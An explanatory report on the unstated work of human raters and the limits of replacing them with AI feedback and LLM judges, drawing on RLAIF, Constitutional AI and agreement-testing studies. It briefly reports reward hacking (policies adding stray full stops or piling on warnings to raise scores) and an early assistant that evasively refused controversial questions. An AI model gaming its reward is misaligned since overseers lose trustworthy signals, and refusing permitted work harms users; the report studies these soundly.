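# What Human Raters Do Besides Rating, and What Happens When AI Feedback Replaces Them

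## What do human raters do, and what takes their place?

Companies that build chatbots or run social media platforms pay people to judge text. A worker may pick the better of two chatbot answers, score a single answer, or decide whether a post that someone has complained about stays up. These workers are called labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or evaluators, and those who decide whether posts stay up are called moderators. This report calls them all raters. Each judgment is often just one number or one word, and companies collect a great many of them to train a model, compare models or police a site.

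Since 2022, language models have taken over a growing share of this work. The most obvious reason is cost. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training language models, that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent.

Human raters do more than produce labels. They run into cases that the instructions did not foresee, and they tell somebody when the system behaves oddly or a rule makes no sense. No metric counts these things, so an organisation that switches to a model returning the same labels for a hundredth of the price can lose them without any change in its figures. Following single items through training, evaluation and moderation, the three places where raters work, helps show what is at stake.

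### A pair of answers in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward outputs that people prefer. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and has seen examples of good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), explains that examples alone fall short because good ones are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

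The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

Developers use many thousands of such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

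P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 82 per cent that a rater picks Ramaphosa. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. In the last step, the developers train the chatbot itself (called the policy) to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They add a penalty for moving far from the starting point, because optimising hard against an imperfect reward model tends to exploit its errors.

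This process receives only a choice from the rater. The rater may have preferred the Ramaphosa answer because it was right, because it advised checking a source, or because it was longer, but the label is the same in each case.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shows more clearly what the raters did. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to a user's prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The labelling screen also had a skip button, which the researchers told them to use when the task was very unclear, and they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers amended the instructions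 when they turned out to be confusing or inconsistent, presumably in part because contractors had asked about them.

Anthropic, another AI company, gave its workers more discretion. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes letting crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmfulness largely by their own intuitions. Each worker held a conversation with the model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked one on a scale that also recorded how strong the preference was. The researchers then discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices, so the reward model's training data did not include how strong each preference was.

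The workers and researchers also communicated a good deal beyond those labels. The researchers messaged a select group of about 30 workers every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, and discussed difficult edge cases there as they came up. Workers also reported bugs. When they pointed out that one type of model responded slowly, which matters to people paid by the task, the researchers raised the pay. At one stage, some workers could rewrite a reply instead of choosing between two, and the researchers stored the rewrite as the better answer. This option affected less than a tenth of the data from that phase. Lambert notes that the interface also had room for comments on the conversation.

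### An answer in an evaluation, a post in a queue

Raters also score answers so that developers can evaluate a model. The work looks much the same as scoring answers for training, but developers use these scores to compare models or judge whether one is ready for use.

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate each answer in their evaluations from 1 to 7, then answer a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Under the written guidance, truth and harmlessness generally outranked helpfulness, but a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless could be rated higher, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, the researchers told contractors to ask which answer they would rather receive from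 a customer assistant, and otherwise to use their best judgment.

Contractors at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones. People can recognise this kind of faulty question more easily by answering it a few hundred times than by reading it on paper.

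A reported post takes a similar route. After a user flags it, the platform puts it in a queue. A moderator checks it against the platform's written policy and decides whether to leave it up, remove it or perhaps restrict it, usually adding a code for the rule it breaks. On many platforms, a moderator who is unsure can escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority or specialist knowledge. The moderator can also ask what the policy is meant to cover, or tell a team leader that the same odd phrase has appeared in twenty posts since the morning. If the post's author appeals, another person may review it afresh.

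### Labels from a model

The move to replace human raters in training began with a problem in Anthropic's earlier RLHF model. It often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. The researchers traced this to the raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, using no human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", for each of the two stages of training.

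In the first stage, a helpful model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. Following fixed instructions, the model then criticises its own answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. In the paper's example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly a crime, and its revised answer advises against the plan. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt and trained a model on the revisions.

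In the reinforcement learning stage, a separate feedback model replaces the human rater. The revised model generates two answers to a prompt. The feedback model then receives the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one principle, for instance to pick the less harmful response, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to A and B as the label, so a label might be 0.7 to 0.3, whereas a human would have just picked one. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, trained a reward model on them, and followed the same steps as RLHF from there. The paper named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

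The original form of RLAIF replaced only one kind of human label, and people still did nearly all the other work. The same reward model was also trained on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, all labelled by humans. Humans also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts. The researchers chose the principles themselves, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and crowdworkers compared the finished models.

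In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) removed human raters from preference labelling altogether. The Google researchers gave an off-the-shelf model a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending to be completed with "1" or "2". They converted the model's probabilities for those two tokens into a label such as 0.6 to 0.4. Models, especially smaller ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. In some runs they had the model write out its reasons first. They then trained a reward model on these labels, which they describe as a form of distillation because the reward model learns to reproduce the labelling model's preferences. Human evaluators liked the resulting policies about as well as ones trained on human labels, or better.

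This arrangement has a weakness that RLHF shares. The reward model learns from answers that the policy gave at the start of training. As the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those, and the scores become less reliable. The researchers call this staleness. Their remedy, direct RLAIF, does without a reward model. During training, the labelling model itself rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the ten possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

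s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the model assigns a probability of 20 per cent to a mark of 6, 50 per cent to 7 and 30 per cent to 8, the score is 7.1, which the researchers then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. Direct RLAIF saves time and avoids stale scores, but it leaves no finished set of labels that someone could sample and read before training. Developers can log the scores, though they can check them only during training or afterwards.

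When the same technique is used for evaluation, it is called an LLM judge, meaning a large language model prompted to score, compare or classify outputs. According to Lambert, the ability emerged with models about as strong as GPT-4. Judges can work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert gives a ten-item example for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its items range from a hard rule that there be exactly five distinct artifacts to softer principles about engaging language. A model often writes the rubric too.

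*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows how literally a model can replace a human rater. In the judge prompt for harmlessness, the researchers address the model as an expert rater, tell it to consider the response carefully and "use your overall judgement", give it questions to ask itself, and state the most important part of the task. Anthropic's crowdworkers had read nearly the same sentences two years earlier, in their instructions for judging helpfulness. But the crowdworkers answered on a graded scale, with advice to stay near the middle when both replies were equally bad, and some of them had a chat channel with Anthropic's researchers. The judge model must reply YES or NO. In a companion prompt, the model predicts which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote and can output only 1 or 2.

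Moderation by language model follows the same pattern. The prompt contains the policy and the post, and the model returns a category, perhaps with a measure of confidence. The platform's software then acts on the category or sends the case to a person. Meta's replacement of moderators is a prominent example.

Models have taken over only part of human raters' work so far, and the extent varies by task. According to Lambert, models now write most of the example answers used for training. Academic studies find that models label preferences about as well as people do, but the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people still create the benchmarks and their correct answers.

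### Stated and unstated jobs

A rater's stated job is what the rater is instructed to do, such as choosing the better of two answers. Raters also do unstated jobs, which are useful things they do while rating that aren't covered by any instruction or metric. When an AI judge replaces the rater, its prompt includes the stated job, sometimes almost word for word. The unstated jobs still get done only if somebody builds them in, for example by adding an "unclear" option or having a person read the model's written reasons.

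One of two older ideas behind the distinction is tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His example was riding a bicycle, which a person can do without being able to explain how they keep their balance. The Anthropic researchers had a similar idea when they chose what to collect from raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they expect human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

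The other idea comes from the study of work. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams distinguish work-as-imagined (how people think a job should be done) from work-as-done (the direct experience of those who do it), without insisting that either is the right one. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health and safety, likewise separates the task a firm prescribes from the task workers carry out. Daniellou recalls that French ergonomists long contrasted "prescribed work" with "real work", and only much later fully worked out the view that prescription is part of the real work. The later view fits raters well, because they spend a good part of their day interpreting the guidelines.

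The two ideas have different consequences for replacing raters. The task of reporting that the model is slow today is easy to describe. It was missing from the instructions because nobody thought of it, and once someone does, the organisation can assign it to another person or to software. A feel for when a polite answer is condescending is harder to convey in a prompt, but a model may still have it. Language models also learn from examples rather than explicit rules, and may pick up a good deal that no one can state. Polanyi's point is a reason to doubt that written guidelines are complete, but it doesn't settle how well a model fills the gaps.

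Unstated work is not always beneficial. The family doctors in *Operational failures and how they influence the work of GPs* spent scarce time and energy making up for badly designed systems. They rarely used the mechanisms for reporting failures that arose outside their practices, partly because they preferred to fix the problem at once for the patient in front of them. The researchers suspect that this labour may be counterproductive in the longer run. A rater who quietly works around a bad guideline may do the same kind of harm, because the labels look fine and so the guideline doesn't get fixed. Better documentation would only partly help. *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* argues that some mismatch between protocol and everyday practice will always remain, since people keep adapting procedures to local circumstances.

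Five unstated jobs recur often enough in accounts of rating to be worth examining one at a time:

- Noticing cases that nobody foresaw. A prompt that fits none of the instructions has to strike someone as strange before anyone can skip it or ask about it.
- Supplying norms and helping to revise them. When OpenAI's contractors asked themselves which answer they would rather receive, the standard they applied was their own.
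- Noticing drift, meaning a gradual change in the model. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained versions of their assistant could tell users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. They tried rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve. Here the researchers did the noticing, but raters who see hundreds of replies a week are well placed for it.
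- Making different mistakes from the model. Raters do not do this on purpose. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, and synthetic ones the reverse, so errors in the synthetic labels are more likely to be systematic.
- Carrying appeals and warnings to someone who can act on them, as Anthropic's workers did with their bugs and their pay.

This list is a way to organize the analysis, not an established taxonomy, and its items overlap. A single message about a strange batch of answers may report both an unforeseen case and a changed model. Which of these tasks appear in the raters' instructions also varies by project. OpenAI told its raters to skip unclear prompts, but elsewhere skipping might be a private habit or a breach of the rules. The recorded examples also come from teams that had given raters a way to contact them and thought the messages worth describing.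 A rater working for a vendor with no chat room and no skip button may have had no way to do most of these things.

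## Does AI feedback match human labels, and what does a match prove?

Bai and colleagues mixed human and AI labels, so their results couldn't show whether the AI labels were as good as the human ones. Lee and colleagues compared the two directly in a paper first released in 2023 and published in 2024.

### Training on each kind of label

The Google researchers used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task they trained one reward model on human preferences and another on the preferences of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 model against each reward model. Human evaluators ranked the answers from these models and from a baseline, the same small model before any reinforcement learning. For the harmlessness task, the evaluators marked each reply as harmless or harmful instead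 of ranking them, because many replies were equally safe.

| What human evaluators decided | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the summary to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Preferred the helpful reply to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Judged the reply harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
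| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

The small gaps on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two policies' answers side by side did not clearly prefer either. On harmlessness, the policy trained on AI labels did significantly better. People tend to like longer answers, and both trained policies wrote summaries averaging over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Adjusting for length removes much of the apparent improvement on summaries, but it affects both policies about equally. The researchers estimated that labelling one pair of summaries costs 6 cents with a model and 67 cents with a person, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training raters or setting up the model.

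This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels in training, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace the raters. The human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected for earlier projects. The data did not include anything Anthropic's crowdworkers had told its researchers on Slack while labeling. The experiment therefore compared two finished sets of labels, without any rater who could object to the question.

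People also did a lot of work on both sides of the comparison. Three evaluators assessed each of about 2,000 sets of answers, and the claim that the two methods are equal rests entirely on their verdicts. To choose the final version of each policy, the researchers took four promising candidates, had a language model compare their answers with the baseline's, and read a dozen examples themselves. They also noticed that policies of both kinds often ended summaries with superfluous full stops or spaces. They suspected reward hacking, meaning that the policies had learned a meaningless way to raise their scores, and wrote code to strip the symbols before the evaluators saw the summaries. Neither human nor AI labels had prevented the problem, so someone had to look at the summaries to find it.

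The researchers also read the policies' outputs and saw differences that the win rates did not capture. The policy trained on human labels sometimes made up plausible details, such as an author's age, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. However, a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these patterns may not hold up on a larger sample.

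### Agreement is a loose guide to the result

Lee and colleagues also measured how often the labelling model chose the same answer as a human rater. With the best prompt for each task, the two agreed 78% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. An earlier estimate found that human raters agreed with each other on 73 to 77% of pairs in the same summary dataset. Lee and colleagues compared their 78% with that estimate, and by this comparison the model seems at least as consistent as a person.

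The comparison favors the model. The researchers measured its agreement with human raters only on pairs of summaries where the rater had been highly confident. They were following an earlier study's procedure, but they didn't recalculate how often humans agreed with each other on those pairs. Two people would presumably agree more often on easy pairs too. The filter also removes the pairs that made a rater hesitate, which are more likely than the easy ones to include a case nobody foresaw.

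Better agreement with human labels did not reliably produce a better policy. The smallest labelling model, PaLM 2 XS, agreed with people on only 63% of the filtered pairs, and in 56% of pairs it favoured the same position even after the researchers swapped the two summaries. Yet evaluators preferred the policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the large model's labels. But when the researchers tried two prompts on the large model, with agreement rates of 76% and 78%, evaluators preferred the policy from the 78% prompt to the other 59% of the time. The reward model behind the less popular policy was nevertheless better at predicting human preferences on new pairs.

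Such a mediocre labeller may have done so well because training on tens of thousands of pairs averages out many labelling errors. Averaging can't remove errors that are all in the same direction, though. The researchers warn that a labelling model can pass on its biases to the policy, and they would keep trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

In their 2026 survey, Liu, Shi and Sun still cite this experiment on how close AI feedback can get to human feedback, and they treat the quality of the match as a key open issue. They add that many systems keep some human supervision because a judge's bias or overconfidence, or a change in the data, can distort what the policy learns. PaLM 2 is an old model by now, and current ones probably agree with people more often.

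One line of research combines many AI labels with a few human ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, take a small sample of pairs with both kinds of label and estimate how far the AI labels distort the training objective:

corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss with AI labels on the sample − loss with human labels on the sample)

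The training loss is the number that training tries to reduce. The term in brackets estimates the judge's bias and, in the full method, also accounts for differences between the answers in the two datasets. The method's error bound includes a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of the disagreement rate to the number of human labels. A judge that disagrees with people on 5% of pairs therefore needs about a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 20% to keep that term the same size.

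The method did well in a simulation. The researchers flipped 40% of the preference labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, a policy trained on the uncorrected mixture beat the baseline 84% of the time. The correction raised this to 93%, compared with 96% for a policy trained on all the true labels. For this task, though, the "human" labels came from another language model, GPT-4o mini. The random flips are a bigger limitation here because they spread the errors evenly. A real judge might make most of its errors on one unusual kind of request, and a small human sample may include too few of those requests to correct the errors.

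### Agreement varies with the task

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, asked 11 language models to reproduce human judgments in 20 datasets with over 70,000 items in total. Where possible, they prompted the models with the original instructions for the human raters. For categorical judgments, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

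GPT-4o, the best model overall, had an average kappa of only 0.28, but its scores varied widely. It scored 0.84 on a test of judging how well answers followed instructions, and 0.58 on a version of that test designed to mislead the judge. It scored about zero on medical safety and −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety. Human raters also agreed poorly on those conversations, perhaps because they had different standards. A single rater's verdicts matched the pooled human verdict with a kappa of just 0.27.

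Two other patterns count against using models to replace people who rate chatbot answers. On graded judgments such as scores out of five, all the models agreed less with experts than with non-experts. They also agreed less with people about machine-written text, the kind chatbot raters judge, than about human-written text.

The scoring method also can't distinguish a judge that declines to answer from one that guesses. Models sometimes refused to answer, and on medical questions many tended to write an explanation instead of choosing a label. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid response with a random label, which was a reasonable way to get the same number of judgments from every model. But a human rater who writes a paragraph instead of ticking a box may be saying that the question is a bad one, and a random label would hide that. In these experiments, the refusals probably owed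 more to the models' safety training than to any insight into the question.

OpenAI's GDPval offers a newer example with much harder items. It is a benchmark of professional work, such as legal documents and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations. As Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe, experts compare a model's work with that of a human professional, which takes them over an hour per comparison. The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. On the 220 public tasks, it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. (The measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner.)

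The five-point gap excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was unlikely to grade reliably. Some required internet access, and others required running software in languages other than Python. It also excludes comparisons where the grader failed to return a valid score. Agreement was lower on the output of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Experts also agreed with one another less as the models improved, because the better work was harder to tell apart from a professional's. An agreement rate measured on older models may therefore overstate how well the same grader does on newer ones. The researchers recommend expert grading and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

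The experts also wrote detailed justifications for their choices. The researchers sorted these and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. The researchers then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and look at its layouts. The prompt got rid of black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and the model's win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points. A model can also write justifications, and they may be just as useful, but the 65.7% figure covers only the verdicts, so it doesn't measure their usefulness.

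### Tests for replacing a rater

Even a carefully measured agreement rate doesn't establish how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes that an LLM judge can replace human raters if it represents the group about as well as a typical member does. The test needs at least three human raters, and the paper suggests that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

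Suppose three raters label a reply. Ana and Ben call it harmful, Chloe calls it harmless, and the judge calls it harmful. The test sets each rater aside in turn and compares that rater and the judge with the other two:

- Without Chloe, the judge agrees with both remaining raters and Chloe agrees with neither, so the judge wins.
- Without Ana, the judge and Ana each agree with Ben and disagree with Chloe. This is a tie, and ties count for both sides.
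- Without Ben, the result is likewise a tie.

Over all the items, this gives two proportions for each rater: how often the judge did at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats a rater if

share for the judge > share for the rater − ε

by a statistically significant margin. If it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once, it passes.

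The allowance ε accounts for the higher cost of human raters. The researchers recommend 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge can still pass if the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85% of items and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 70%. The allowance is largest for the most reliable raters, which makes more sense for saving money than for protecting quality. The results also depend heavily on its size. When the researchers reduced it below 0.05, the models they tested failed on every dataset but one. Above 0.3, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset.

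With the recommended allowances, the researchers tried six models on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations. This task is the closest of the ten to RLHF labelling, but the dataset was small and had only three raters.

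A model can also pass on a whole dataset but fail on parts of it. On the skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When rating emotional support for queer teenagers, every model did well on sensitivity, but on four of the ten questions, none passed. The questions the models struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

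Better prompting doesn't reliably bring AI labels closer to human ones. Calderon and colleagues found that worked examples generally helped and that asking for written reasoning often hurt. Lee and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, and Bavaresco and colleagues found no systematic improvement from either technique.

The test has a more basic limitation. The researchers prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge always returns the majority vote, so reporting something the others missed counts against a rater. This ideal is sensible when the majority is usually right and dissent is mostly carelessness, but it is poorly suited to finding cases that most people overlook.

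The researchers also point out that a judge that always answered 5 would pass on one set of summaries, because the majority label for consistency was 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases. They suggest weighting each item by how rare its majority label is. A score given to 2% of items would get a weight of 50, and the common score of 5 would get about 1.1. This helps with rare labels, but an unforeseen case doesn't usually have a label of its own. A strange prompt where the right choice is answer B gets the same weight as every ordinary prompt where the right choice is B.

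He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, take a different approach. They ask whether a model can join a group of raters without changing how much the group agrees. They measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The researchers calculate alpha for the human group, then replace one person at a time with the model and recalculate it. They repeat this on many random samples of the items and test whether the average change is too small to matter. They take the threshold for this test from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

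GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It failed on the truthfulness of political statements, although alpha only moved from 0.098 to 0.100. The results there varied too much to establish equivalence, but this doesn't show that the model was worse.

Alphas this low mean that the people barely agreed with one another, so replacing one of them could do little to lower agreement. The groups were also large, with 19 raters for films and 43 for political statements, and He and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one person shrinks in proportion to group size. Even random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090 on the political statements, though they did fail the test. GPT-4o mini's labels for those statements were visibly different from the human ones, because it avoided "true" and "false" and kept to the middle of the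 scale, but this barely affected average agreement.

### Thirty items in a thousand

The problem with averages is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a company has 1,000 items with human labels. The instructions cover 970 of them reasonably well, and the other 30 are cases that nobody foresaw. The company tries out two judges:

| | Matches on 970 ordinary items | Matches on 30 unforeseen items | Overall agreement |
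|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 776 (80%) | 3 (10%) | 77.9% |
| Judge B | 756 (78%) | 23 (77%) | 77.9% |

The two judges have the same overall match rate because Judge A's 20 extra matches on ordinary items offset its 20 extra failures on strange ones. If the company tuned the prompt to gain one more match on the ordinary items, Judge A would have the higher overall rate.

Even if both judges did equally well on ordinary items, the rare cases would barely affect their agreement rates. With 776 ordinary matches, a judge that got all 30 unforeseen items wrong would score 77.6%, and one that got them all right would score 80.6%. That three-point difference is smaller than the roughly four points by which chance alone typically moves an agreement rate of this size in a random sample of 100 items.

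The Alternative Annotator Test uses a sample of 50 to 100 items, which would contain between one and three of the unforeseen cases on average. A sample of 50 would have about a 22% chance of containing none, and a sample of 100 about a 5% chance. These sizes are adequate for the test's purpose, which is to find out whether a judge is a reasonable substitute in general.

The natural remedy is to score the 30 items separately. This works well for rare cases that somebody has already recognised, such as posts in a particular dialect or requests for medical advice. For new kinds of case, somebody first has to notice that the items belong together. The human labels for such items may also be unreliable, since a rater who is baffled by an item and can't skip it might guess. Judge A's 3 matches out of 30 would then reflect the quality of the raters' labels as much as the quality of the judge's.

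If the 3% of items are odd formatting requests, Judge A is probably acceptable to the company. But if they include the first examples of a new scam, the company would much prefer Judge B and would also want to know about those examples.

### Which unstated jobs show up in an agreement rate?

An agreement rate is best at measuring whether an AI judge applies the raters' norms. If raters share a sense of when a polite answer is condescending, their labels reflect it. A judge that keeps matching those labels has learned the same standard, or one that produces similar labels on the items tested. The rate doesn't measure the work of revising norms, such as telling the researchers that a guideline makes no sense. Differences between raters also count as noise in the rate, though they may be informative.

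For unforeseen cases, the agreement rate only weakly reflects whether the judge chose the same label as a person, and it doesn't show whether anyone noticed that the case was unusual. Judge B could match the raters on 23 strange items without flagging any of them as strange. A rater who chose the wrong label and then asked in the chat room what the prompt meant would lower the agreement rate but be more useful to the researchers.

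A single agreement rate describes one judge and one set of outputs at one time, so detecting drift requires repeated measurements, with people labeling new outputs each time. A company that removes all its raters after a successful test can no longer make these measurements.

The agreement rate counts disagreements without recording which items they are on, so it gives little evidence of whether a judge makes different mistakes from people or from other judges. Two judges with the same score may fail on the same items or on entirely different ones. A mistake shared by the raters and the judge counts as a success. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that researchers may need to check the human raters as well.

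The agreement rate doesn't count raters' appeals and warnings, because they aren't labels. An AI judge could have matched every preference that Anthropic's crowdworkers entered without telling anyone about the slow model.

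## Who notices a case that the instructions did not foresee?

An out-of-distribution case is an item unlike those people had in mind when they wrote the instructions, prompted the judge or trained the reward model. To handle one well, a rater has to notice that the item doesn't fit, decline to force a label onto it, and tell someone why, and then someone has to change the task.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, gives a small example of a case the instructions missed. Its LLM judge had to decide whether an agent had abstained from a task. Some agents blocked the one problematic step and completed the safe parts, which the judge at first didn't recognise as abstaining. *AgentAbstain* added "partial abstention" to the rubric while checking the judge against three human annotators. In the final comparison, the judge disagreed with the human majority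 on only 4 of 200 responses. The judge applied the rubric well once people had revised it, but nobody had asked it whether a rule was missing.

A judge that must return a score can fail at any of the four steps, and the data look the same whichever step failed. It may mistake an unusual item for an ordinary one. It may also note in its written reasoning that the item is unusual, but the software keeps only the score. Some of this loss comes from the required response format rather than the model. A human rater with no skip button must also give a score, but may still be able to complain to a colleague or team leader.

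### When the policy moves away from its reward model

Training also produces out-of-distribution cases. Suppose a reward model learns from answers that contain at most two warnings, and raters usually prefer the answer with more of them. Because warnings raise the reward, the policy adds more of them, and late in training it puts ten in every answer. No rater has compared answers like these, so the reward model extrapolates from its training data and may score them highest of all. This is the staleness that Lee and colleagues describe, and there are three ways to deal with it.

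Developers can collect new human labels on the policy's latest answers, though this adds cost and delay. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. A rater who compares an answer containing ten warnings with one containing three can prefer the second, which corrects the reward model, and can also mention that the assistant has started to nag.

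Iterated AI labelling follows the same cycle with a model as the labeller. It keeps the reward model up to date with the policy, although Lee and colleagues call it time-consuming. But the labelling model and its prompt stay the same from round to round. If that model also rates responses with warnings more highly, every round trains the policy to add them.

Direct scoring uses no reward model, so it avoids the problem of a reward model going stale. Lee and colleagues tested it with their smallest labelling model. Human evaluators preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained through a reward model with the same labelling model. When evaluators compared the two policies with each other, they chose the directly scored one 60% of the time. Fresher scores may explain only part of this gain, since dropping the reward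 model also removes any mistakes it made in copying the labeller. Direct scoring still scores every answer, including ones that the writer of the scoring prompt never imagined. The researchers didn't compare either remedy with fresh human labels.

### Questions the judge could not have answered

An item can also be strange to a judge because the judge doesn't know the subject. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 160 questions and reference answers written by financial professionals, who spent about an hour per question, and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human verdicts of "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure". Five of the models then served as judges.

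In one task, the judge had to say which of two responses was correct. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa and split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself.

| Reference answer in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o got right | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
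| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer, and seeing its own wrong answer seems to have made it worse. With a human reference answer, it judged these questions almost as well as the ones it could answer. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, could judge better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

Unlike the judges, the human raters had a "Not Sure" option. The researchers set aside as ambiguous the 14% of items on which the human raters either reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. Excluding them makes sense in a study of accuracy, but it removes the items on which a good rater would have declined to decide.

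References therefore work well for questions that somebody foresaw well enough to answer in advance, but they also have to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. In their experiments, a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. References also work best where only one answer is acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), references raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919 on one set of 500 pairs. On summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors, though the effect was weak and depended on the scoring method.

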